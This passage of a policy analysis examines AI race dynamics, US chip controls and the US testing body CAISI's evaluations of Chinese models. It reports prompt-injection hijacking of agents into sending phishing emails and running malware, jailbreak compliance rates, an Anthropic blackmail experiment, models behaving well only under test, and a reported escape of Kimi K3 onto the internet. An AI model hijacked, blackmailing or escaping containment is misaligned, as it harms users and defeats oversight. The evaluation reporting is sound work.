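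A lead could provide time for caution. A developer that is 12 months ahead can stop for almost 12 months to test a dangerous system without being overtaken. That time is most valuable late in development, because researchers learn more about controlling powerful AI when they have a powerful system to study, and they may be able to use it to help with the research. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), which opposes racing, lists this among the main arguments for racing, since slowing all AI development would also slow some safety research.

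But the developer has to be ahead of its American competitors too. If Anthropic stopped for six months, OpenAI or Google could overtake it, however far behind the Chinese companies were. Chip controls on China don't prevent this, but a law could require all American companies to slow down together.

A lead can also disappear. Contributors to Lawfare point out that competitors rapidly copy and distil AI knowledge, and that the competition has no end point after which the winner is safe. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would give one country a decisive military advantage only if its abilities improved extremely quickly, since otherwise rivals could catch up or intervene. Such rapid improvement would also leave safety researchers very little time to adapt their methods. If AI sped up its own development tenfold, a six-month lead would contain about five years of progress at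 the earlier pace.

Leading AI companies have a mixed record of spending their time on safety. Anthropic passed up sales when it withheld Mythos from general release, although it kept developing and releasing other models. OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on controlling superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that it disbanded the team in 2024 and reportedly never kept the promise.

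The government may not insist on caution either. Rendall and colleagues write that the Trump administration has declared that it aims for global dominance in AI but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that some Manhattan Project scientists feared an atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race might accept a risk of losing control above 10% because falling behind seemed worse.

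Amodei's argument about democracy has a related weakness. A few people in a company or government agency would control the first superintelligence, and Katzke and Futerman point out that this group would have a decisive advantage over other Americans as well as over China. That would make a coup easier. A project run quickly and in secret would also be hard for Congress or the public to supervise.

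The evidence that the controls affect the lead is better, at least in computing power. In a debate reported by IT Brief New Zealand, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund, an American policy organisation, quoted DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money had never been the company's problem, but bans on advanced chips were. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of more than 95% between the computing power used for a model and its performance on standard tests. This correlation does not show how far a skilled laboratory falls behind when it has somewhat fewer chips and better algorithms.

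Phenomenal World (2025) considers the Biden-era restrictions at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. As Jeffrey Ding argued in ChinAI, a push towards Chinese-made chips matters more the longer very powerful AI takes to arrive.

### How China might respond

Supporters can discount China's response if each country will race whatever the other does. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the supporters' view with invented scores. Each country gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country does better by racing in either case, even though both would prefer mutual restraint to both racing.

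Katzke and Futerman argue that the supporters' own assumptions lead to a different game. If superintelligence could defeat any army, losing control of it would be catastrophic for the country that built it, and rivals might start a war to stop its development. Winning is therefore not very attractive. They score mutual restraint at 10 for each country and a mutual race at 1 for each. If only one country races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. In this game, which they call a trust dilemma, a country should race only if it expects the other to race.

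By their numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will also hold back is more than one in nine. If the payoff from racing alone were 9, that chance would have to be more than one in two. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how bad it would be to win the race.

Katzke and Futerman accept that a well-informed government might still choose to race. Suppose American officials believe there is a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they do not. If they consider a Chinese victory as bad as losing control, they will go ahead. By the same reasoning, a verifiable agreement that cut the chance of China building it to below 10% would change their decision. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues likewise argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

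If China feared a decisive American advantage, it could steal the technology, which would cancel the lead, or sabotage the project. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* warns that harsher American controls may push Beijing to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan. China might also put more effort into superintelligence than it had planned. The rivalry can also weaken the position of people in China who want stricter safety rules. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai said that the American AI Action Plan, which begins by declaring a race for global dominance, had made it very hard to argue for such rules.

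War seems the least likely of these responses for now. Rendall and colleagues think leaders will probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it. They also find it hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over research that looks harmless. They think this could change if one country's AI visibly began to improve itself very quickly. So far Beijing has complained, promoted its own chips and threatened countermeasures. It also agreed in May 2026 to resume official talks while the main controls were still in force, so the controls have not made cooperation impossible.

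### The race model

*Racing to the precipice* models how a wider lead and a more hostile rival can have opposite effects on safety. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score in the race is its capability minus s. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, which succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

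Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and the other team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team does not care who wins if e = 0, and considers the other team's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by reducing its own safety to just below s − Δ. It can then expect a value of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). The follower has no reason to overtake as long as

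s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ is at least e. The table applies this formula to a hypothetical export control.

| Situation | Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (s) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the control | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 60% |
| Control widens the lead only | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 40% |
| Control also raises enmity | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.375 | 62.5% |

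The control makes AI much safer if enmity stays the same. If enmity rises to 0.8, the risk is slightly higher than before the control, even though the lead has grown by half. At an enmity of 0.75, the risk is unchanged.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that both teams feel the same enmity, but the calculation depends on the follower's enmity, because the follower decides whether to take risks to overtake. So the control can backfire if it makes Beijing more afraid of an American victory, even when Washington's attitude has not changed. Talk of an "eternal 1991" could also increase that fear.

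Ding also doubts that a large American lead necessarily makes outcomes safer. In ChinAI, he quotes a passage from Armstrong and colleagues, who find that when each team knows only its own capability, extra teams make a disaster more likely if cutting corners is a good way to win, and less likely if skill matters much more. But the passage is about the number of teams, not the size of the lead. When teams know each other's capabilities, the model supports Anthropic's claim that a wider lead makes the leader safer, all else being equal. Ding would have had a better argument if he had cited the effect of enmity between teams.

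The model does support Ding's doubt when teams know only their own capabilities. Each team then bases its precautions on its own capability, so being ahead does not by itself make it more careful. Armstrong and colleagues also found that disaster is least likely when no team knows any capabilities, including its own. This counts against the hope that more openness will calm a race, although inspections to confirm that both sides have stopped differ from publishing who is ahead.

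The model leaves out much of what matters for policy. Δ is the gap between the two best teams, which may both be American. In the model, precautions only slow a team down, whereas real safety research can also improve a product. Each team makes a single choice, with no theft, sabotage, war or treaty, and the paper excludes teams that would rather have a disaster than see their rival win. Nobody has measured Δ or e for the United States and China, so the model cannot show whether the controls have raised or lowered the risk. It does show that a wider lead is not enough to make AI safer.

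### Sharing safety technology with China

If an accident in China could harm Americans, the United States has reason to help China build safer AI. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) compares such help to the sharing of permissive action links, which help prevent the unauthorised launch of nuclear weapons. The United States shared this technology with the Soviet Union during the Cold War because it wanted its rival's weapons under reliable control. Earlier contact between experts had made this easier, while a lack of such contact hindered similar cooperation with China and Pakistan.

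RAND is wary of doing the same with AI, because many safety techniques also make models more capable. Developers train models on human ratings to make them behave well, but China could use the same method to make models follow Communist Party ideology. A test of whether a model can hack could help someone train it to hack. Research into how models work internally has occasionally led to more efficient designs, which would be especially useful to companies short of chips. Safer AI might also encourage China to use AI in weapons, just as American officials feared that better locks would lead Pakistan to keep its nuclear weapons at higher readiness.

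RAND therefore suggests that it would be safer to cooperate on non-technical subjects such as risk management, agreed danger thresholds and accident reporting. China has useful experience with incident reporting, which all three of its AI regulations at the time required in some form. RAND accepts that Chinese researchers will probably discover most technical secrets themselves eventually, but thinks that even a few months' lead could matter if AI starts to advance much faster.

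Rendall and colleagues are more willing to share. They think joint safety research could succeed even if other agreements fail, and that it would make whoever builds superintelligence first more likely to know how to align it.

In a small extension of the race model, a shared technique that halved how much precautions slow both teams would raise the leader's safety in the first row of the table from 0.40 to 0.80, the same gain as from doubling the lead. If the leader kept the technique to itself, it could reach complete safety, but in this version of the model the leader always wins. Sharing the technique offers some protection if the leader loses, and someone who worries mainly about accidents should be willing to give up some of the lead for that protection. RAND's reluctance makes sense if China's progress is itself a threat, but that is a competitive concern as well as a safety one.

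### How far this supports the co-optation claim

Many supporters of an American lead seem sincerely worried about AI. Amodei wrote about accidents long before the chip controls, and Aschenbrenner's plan makes sense only if superintelligence is dangerous. Their sincerity is consistent with the claim that the safety community was co-opted, but the community also did some of the co-opting. Its members adopted a fear that technology and defence companies were already using, gave it a stronger justification, and took it into government and frontier companies.

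Two officials in the Trump White House have since kept the goal of beating China but dropped the main reason the safety community had given for it. Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". David Sacks, then the White House AI chief, said that winning the race means the world runs on American technology. Opponents of regulation also used the goal against safety rules. Transformer reports that in 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website against a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, claiming that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

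The charge that AI safety is a tool for containing China does not apply to the whole safety community. Tegmark, Ó hÉigeartaigh and others want to work with China because they also fear losing control of AI. The charge best fits supporters who want to widen the American lead but do not say when they would use it for safety. If the lead is never used that way, it gives the United States a competitive advantage, whatever the reasons for seeking it. Aschenbrenner wrote that the United States could use part of its lead for safety "if necessary", and Anthropic's 2028 paper did not ask any American laboratory to slow down. The slowdown proposal of September 2026 did ask American companies to slow down.

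## From AI Safety Institute to Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The US government has one body whose main job is to test frontier models. Chinese critics can point to its history as a simple case of safety giving way to competition. The Trump administration removed "safety" from its name in June 2025, and by the end of September the body had published a report on the dangers of Chinese AI.

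### The institute under Biden

Joe Biden created the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 through an executive order. Its mission was to lead American work on AI safety and trust, including evaluating advanced models, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards. It could not give companies orders, so it depended on their consent. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let it test major new models before and after release, and the institute did some of this testing with its British counterpart.

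The institute treated national security as part of safety before Trump returned to office. Biden's October 2024 memorandum assigned it to test AI models for hacking and weapons risks, as well as for malicious behaviour by the models themselves. The next month it set up a taskforce to test for such risks with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. The taskforce's subjects included "conventional military capabilities". Officials said in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* that the work would help maintain American leadership in AI and stop adversaries from misusing American innovation.

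The announcement came just before the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, held in San Francisco without China. A Chinese observer could already have noticed that the institute worked with the American armed forces and not with Chinese scientists. But officials described the danger as the misuse of American technology, and they did not ask the taskforce to look for faults in Chinese models.

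### What Lutnick changed

Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, announced the new name on 3 June 2025. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Lutnick was accusing other Americans of using national security as a pretext. Guo Jiakun made the same kind of charge when he said the Diffusion Rule hid its "real purpose", and he gave more evidence than Lutnick did. Lutnick named no regulation, and the institute's own tests were voluntary. He may have meant the Diffusion Rule, which the department had decided to rescind a month earlier, or Biden's AI policy in general.

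Lutnick kept national security as a reason for oversight. He said innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", but their systems would have to remain "secure to our national security standards".

Many of the tasks listed for CAISI were familiar, including writing voluntary guidelines, making voluntary testing agreements with companies and coordinating with other agencies. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* concluded that its primary role was "more or less the same". Paulo Carvao (2025) disagreed in an opinion piece a month later. He saw a shift from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competitiveness.

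Carvao gets some support from the wording of CAISI's focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Loss of control is harder to demonstrate than a model's ability to give useful advice on making a toxin, because researchers worry partly about systems that don't exist yet and partly about models that behave well only during testing. The words "such as" leave room for this risk, and Anthropic's blackmail experiment shows that some of it is demonstrable. But Biden's memorandum had explicitly asked about models acting maliciously on their own, while Lutnick's statement uses the phrase "covert, malicious behavior" only in a passage about adversaries' AI.

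The main addition was work on those adversaries' AI systems. CAISI was to compare them with American systems, look for backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in them, and track the adoption of foreign AI and "the state of international AI competition". Unlike a backdoor, the number of people who use a Chinese model is not a safety problem in itself, although it affects how much harm a flaw could do. The department also named the Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes the chip controls, as one of CAISI's regular partners.

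The last task was to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and to help ensure "U.S. dominance of international AI standards". A good technical standard makes AI safer whichever country writes it. Officials might have justified seeking dominance by arguing that Chinese standards would spread surveillance or censorship, but they did not do so in the statement. The statement also gives the government's testers a role in resisting foreign rules, some of which are bound to be safety rules.

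| | AI Safety Institute, 2023 to May 2025 | CAISI, from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | Lead American work on AI safety and trust | Evaluate and "enhance" commercial AI while keeping it secure |
| Risks | Cyber, chemical, biological, nuclear and military risks; models acting maliciously on their own | "Demonstrable" risks such as cyber, biological and chemical ones; backdoors and political influence in adversaries' AI |
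| Relations with companies | Voluntary testing agreements | Voluntary testing agreements |
| American partners | Defence, energy, homeland security and health agencies | More than ten agencies by May 2026; export control officials |
| Work abroad | International network of safety institutes | The same network; opposing foreign regulation; dominance of standards |

### The DeepSeek evaluation

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed CAISI to study Chinese frontier models and publish the results. CAISI published the first report on 30 September. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its later version R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method). Some were public, and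 CAISI had built others privately with universities and federal agencies.

One group of tests examined agents, AI systems that carry out tasks such as managing a user's email. An attacker can hijack an agent by slipping it instructions that divert it from the user's task. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents running on American frontier models. In the simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

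CAISI tested the models on openly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, a way of wording prompts to get round a model's refusals. R1-0528 responded to 94% of the requests, and the American reference models responded to 8%.

CAISI also asked politically sensitive questions and counted inaccurate or misleading answers that matched Communist Party narratives. DeepSeek's models gave four times as many of these as the American models. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than V3.1. One American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies as GPT-5-mini, did about as well as V3.1 for 35% less money. CAISI reported that downloads of DeepSeek models had grown by nearly 1,000% since January.

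### How much the 94% shows

The jailbreak result is good evidence that DeepSeek had done less than its American rivals to make its models refuse harmful requests. Anthropic's test of R1 with questions about biological weapons had also suggested this, though Anthropic is a competitor. But the two percentages are a poor measure of how dangerous the models are. Anyone who downloads the weights of DeepSeek's models or OpenAI's gpt-oss can remove the refusals altogether. The test therefore measures only what a casual user can get from an unmodified model.

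CAISI may also have compared filtered products with unfiltered models. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Opus 4 are closed models, so CAISI had to reach them through an online service, where companies can add filters that are separate from the model. In later tests, CAISI ran Chinese models on its own servers without such filters. If it did the same with DeepSeek's models in 2025, the comparison is fair for a business that wants to host them itself, since the business would get no filters either, but it is less relevant to people who use DeepSeek's app.

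The sharpest public criticism came from Eric Hartford, who makes open models. His *The Demonization of DeepSeek* accused NIST of turning open science into a security scare and pointed out that the report contains no evidence of backdoors, malicious code or stolen data. He is right that the evaluation found none of these, and backdoors were among the dangers Lutnick had told CAISI to look for. But a model can be easy to hijack even if nobody sabotaged it, so finding no backdoor does not rebut the hijacking results.

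The test of political narratives could detect only Chinese government propaganda. American models may well repeat official American views, and CAISI did not report testing for that. The results still matter to someone who relies on a chatbot for the history of Taiwan, but they concern political influence rather than the harms that the safety community worries about. Cost and adoption have even less to do with those harms.

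MeriTalk reported that CAISI's staff called the results preliminary, acknowledged "methodological limitations" and denied asserting that any model was superior "on any specific task or in general". Yet Secretary Lutnick, whose comments NIST published with the findings, announced that "American AI dominates" and that DeepSeek's weakness "shows why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". His warning covered every AI system made outside the United States, including those of allies, although the testers had examined only three foreign models, all from one Chinese company. This is a fairly clear case of co-optation, in which a politician used real weaknesses found by technicians to sell American products.

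### Later reports on Chinese models

Later reports were less favorable to the United States. In December 2025 CAISI assessed Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and judged it the most capable Chinese model yet, though still behind leading American ones. When the model was questioned in Chinese, its answers matched about 26% of Communist Party talking points. The figure was 7% in English and lower in Spanish and Arabic. The censorship therefore affected Chinese speakers far more than Americans.

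The next DeepSeek report, on V4 Pro, has no political test. CAISI (2026) estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, using a method that psychologists developed for exams. The method gives every model an ability θ and every task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

The odds of success, p/(1 − p), are then e^(θ − δ). Dividing one model's odds by another's cancels the difficulty, so a given gap in ability produces the same ratio of odds on every task. CAISI rescaled the abilities so that a 400-point lead multiplies the odds by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times V4 Pro's. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months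 earlier.

The gap varied widely between tests, which a single number doesn't show. On three mathematics contests, V4 Pro came within three percentage points of GPT-5.5. On a set of hacking challenges it scored 32% against GPT-5.5's 71%, and on a private test of translating software between programming languages it scored 44% against 78%. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was only about two months behind. CAISI has the stronger claim because it fixed its list of tests in advance and kept some of them private, so developers could not train for those, though a different list would have produced a different number of months.

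The cost comparison had reversed since 2025. V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American equivalent, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI stated this plainly in a heading, although the finding helps a Chinese company sell its product.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July, is the most balanced of the reports. It found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at the time, with hacking abilities similar to those of a Claude model from February. No publicly known hijacking attack worked on GLM-5.2, and the model refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, even with a jailbreak. But it never refused when testers had it work on real exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws), and it answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did.

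According to the appendix, when CAISI tested safeguards, it ran the American models with their developers' filters on and the Chinese models with no filters, to match how people would use each. When it tested ability, it switched the American filters off. Both choices are defensible, but the first means that the safeguard scores compare an American service with a Chinese model on its own.

Two weeks later CAISI and the British institute published a joint test of Moonshot's Kimi K3, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Testers gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The most capable models took over the program in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole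 attack once in ten attempts, on a network with no defenders, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

These numbers weaken Lutnick's message. If the danger is an AI system that can break into computers, the most dangerous systems CAISI tested were American. Their developers lower the risk considerably by keeping the weights private and adding filters, but these systems' hacking ability is still a reason to test American models at least as rigorously as Chinese ones.

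### A small office in 2026

CAISI had little money for this work and even less influence. Its regular budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that a government loan brought CAISI's funds for 2026 to about $15 million and that the British institute has more than three times the staff. It still rates CAISI's technical talent among the strongest in Washington. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, led work on aligning models at OpenAI and is one of the best-known researchers in the safety community.

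The office had no stable leadership. In April the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and NIST's director took over as acting head. When the government put export controls on two Anthropic models that summer, CAISI had tested the technology but seems to have had little say in the decision.

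Trump's executive order of 2 June assigned the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to design classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The Commerce Department got only a consultative role, according to the Brennan Center. The same month, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they put the order into effect. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, linked the pause to fears that people could misuse Mythos and similar models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Those fears could justify withholding some details, since criminals may also use a report on what a model can do to decide which one to use.

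Members of both parties objected, and both cited China. Republican senator Ted Budd asked for publication to resume, arguing that open findings help American researchers and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek let businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained to Lutnick in August that CAISI no longer published results on Chinese propaganda, although the AI Action Plan had called for them. He also asked how the department would respond to reports that Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment onto the internet (Khanna, 2026). CAISI's defenders in Congress evidently thought that competition with China was a good argument for funding safety tests.

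By late October the government had renamed the body again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. According to the Associated Press story, two former officials said its staff recently had to start reporting informally to a White House office. Some critics fear political interference with its findings, while others hope being closer to the president will bring it more money.

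The center's technical work continued under its third name. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes 600 chemistry questions that could serve good or bad purposes. Scale AI developed them with the government and ran them on about 30 frontier models, which usually answered even when they had recognised that a question might be dangerous. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), the center asked in November for comments on draft guidance about measuring how much AI helps people do things they could not do alone. Safety researchers have been asking the same question about amateur weapon makers for years.

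### Britain and the international network

Britain dropped "safety" from its institute's name before the United States did. It renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, almost four months before Lutnick's announcement. As in the United States, the security work began before the name changed. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* dates the institute's tests in areas "critical to national security and public safety" back to November 2023.

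The international network is also now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is still not a member. The members kept cooperating after the change, meeting in Seoul in July 2026 and publishing shared advice on how to test AI.

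"Safety" had therefore fallen out of favor with several governments, so its removal from the American name proves little about China. Britain is the more useful comparison for what happened after the renaming. Its AI Security Institute publishes test results for models from the United States, an ally, as well as for Chinese models, including GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. According to Digital Today, it reported that GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of its hardest hacking tasks and Mythos 68.6%.

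### Do American models get the same scrutiny?

CAISI does test American models. On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would submit new models before release for checks on cyberattacks, military misuse and other security flaws. The department then deleted the page without explanation, as The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* reported. CAISI also helped analyse a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 frontier models, and it reported that attackers succeeded at least once against every model. This result qualifies the DeepSeek evaluation, because it shows that the American advantage in security is a matter of degree.

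Even so, the public record is lopsided. All five assessments described above, from DeepSeek in 2025 to Kimi K3, evaluated a Chinese model against American ones, and CAISI seems to have published no equivalent report on an American model. Officials ordered the pause in June, but the last two assessments still came out in July. Transformer found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents on their newest models list several weaknesses discovered by the British institute and none discovered by CAISI.

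Part of this has an innocent explanation. CAISI can download a Chinese open-weight model and publish its findings, but it has access to unreleased American models only with their developers' consent, which may not extend to publishing the results. Britain depends on the same consent, though, and still publishes. American secrecy has also grown. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August and has not released it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House later refused to give key documents about the framework to a non-profit that had sued for them. Outsiders cannot tell whether American companies face strict tests in private or hardly any.

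The institute's work has also required little sacrifice from the United States. Its tests are voluntary, and Lutnick wanted it to help protect American companies from foreign rules. Its staff have come closest to a sacrifice by publishing results that favour Chinese companies, such as V4 Pro's lower cost. This is evidence that the testers are honest, but not evidence about the people who set their tasks.

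A Chinese developer gained nothing from a good result, either. GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking much better than DeepSeek's models had, but no official suggested that safer models might bring easier access to chips. CAISI would be an obvious body to verify such a deal, since it already knows how to test Chinese models and has worked with a foreign government on one of them.

### Was it always like this?

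A critic could say that the new name only made explicit what the institute had been from the start. The best evidence for this is the November 2024 taskforce. Biden's officials were already talking about American leadership and adversaries, and their successors kept and enlarged the taskforce. The institute had also helped found a network that did not include China.

That reading leaves out too much. In 2024 the institute mostly tested American models, at the request of a president who wanted to know whether they might act maliciously on their own. The goals of dominating standards and resisting foreign regulation, and the duty to publish reports on Chinese AI, all date from 2025. A more accurate reading is that the institute already had two purposes, safety and national advantage, and a new government gave much more weight to the second. The order of events fits the co-optation claim well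 but the pretext claim badly, because a government using safety as a pretext would have no reason to remove the word from the institute's name.

The government co-opted the center only half-heartedly. If it had valued AI testing mainly as a weapon against China, it would have had good reason to fund the work, keep a director in place and continue publishing results on propaganda. But the DeepSeek report of 1 May 2026, two weeks before Trump's visit to Beijing, no longer included the political test. By November the center still had $10 million a year and no permanent head.

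## Conflicts between safety advocates and the US government

AI safety advocates and the US government have often quarrelled in public since early 2025, whereas we would expect them to mostly agree if AI safety were simply an instrument of American strategy. Most of the disputes involved Anthropic, although it wants to stay ahead of China as much as the government does.

### Vance in Paris

Vice-President JD Vance set out the new administration's view of AI safety at an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025, three weeks after taking office. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said (The Washington Times, 2025). He had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than safety (CyberScoop, 2025). Adamson and Madhani (2025) described the speech as a rebuke to European efforts to curb AI's risks.

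In Grabien's transcript, *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*, Vance did accuse "hostile foreign adversaries" of using AI to rewrite history, spy on users and censor speech, and he promised to block such efforts. These are complaints about propaganda and surveillance, not about accidents or loss of control. He also said that not all concerns about safety "go out the window", a concession Hodges (2025) quotes approvingly in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*.

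The speech weakens the pretext claim, at least for this administration. A government that wanted to hide a policy of containment behind safety would have had good reason to praise safety at a summit of world leaders. Vance instead stated the competitive aim openly, saying that the United States leads in AI and "plans to keep it that way", according to Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup*. The speech does not affect the effect claim, because the main chip controls on China stayed in force.

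### Sacks's charge against Anthropic

David Sacks, the former White House AI chief who still advises Trump, accuses Anthropic of using fear to win regulation that suits it. Fudan University researchers trace the quarrel to 2025, when Sacks argued that the company's safety campaign was hurting American start-ups. After Anthropic called in June 2026 for the option of a pause, he said the company was trying to get the government to protect its position by comparing AI to nuclear weapons, even as it continued to build AI. He thought its real aim was to suppress cheaper open-source models.

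*I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that by September Sacks was suggesting that a new wave of warnings was a coordinated "psyop" linked to the coming elections and to competition from open-source AI. He also speaks of a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials.

Sacks and the Chinese critics both say that Anthropic exaggerates danger for gain, but Sacks, unlike them, says this mainly hurts American start-ups. The two complaints overlap on open models. Some of the best are Chinese, so rules against open models would hurt Chinese laboratories too. If Sacks is right, Anthropic has used safety for commercial ends, which would support a version of the co-optation claim. But his accusation weakens the idea that Washington and Anthropic are running a joint campaign against China, because he was in charge of AI policy at the White House when the quarrel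 began.

Sacks offers little evidence of motive except that Anthropic might benefit. Trump does not seem to agree that it would. RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) reported that in September he asked why AI companies wanted regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy".

### Two limits on military use

The most expensive dispute was over Anthropic's $200 million contract with the Pentagon. Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its chronology of the dispute from a later court opinion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei,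 and gave him three days to accept similar wording. Amodei refused two days later.

Amodei argued that mass domestic surveillance would undermine democratic values. He objected to autonomous weapons on more practical grounds, writing in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026) that frontier models were "not reliable enough" to power them.

On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Fudan University's researchers note that the government had previously reserved this label for foreign strategic competitors. Hegseth formalized the decision on 3 March, and three days later the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other companies, including OpenAI and Google, to put their AI on its classified networks for "lawful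 operational use", wording close to what Anthropic had rejected.

Anthropic said the restriction would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 alone. It sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal powers. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was unlawful retaliation, calling it "illegal and baseless" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude's presence in its systems as a national security risk. Anthropic was considering a further appeal (Press Rundown, 2026, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*).

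This is good evidence against the pretext claim in Anthropic's case. A company that used safety talk only to win favour in Washington and damage Chinese rivals would have signed the contract, as Anthropic's American competitors did. The Fudan researchers suspect that the limits are part of Anthropic's brand, and a reputation for principle may well attract customers. But billions of dollars is a high price for that reputation, and Anthropic could not have known in February that it would win any of the cases.

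The dispute is weaker evidence of the government's motives towards China, because neither limit concerned Chinese AI. But the administration was willing to treat a leading American laboratory much as it treats a foreign adversary, which would be strange if the laboratory were its partner in containing China.

### The directive of 12 June 2026

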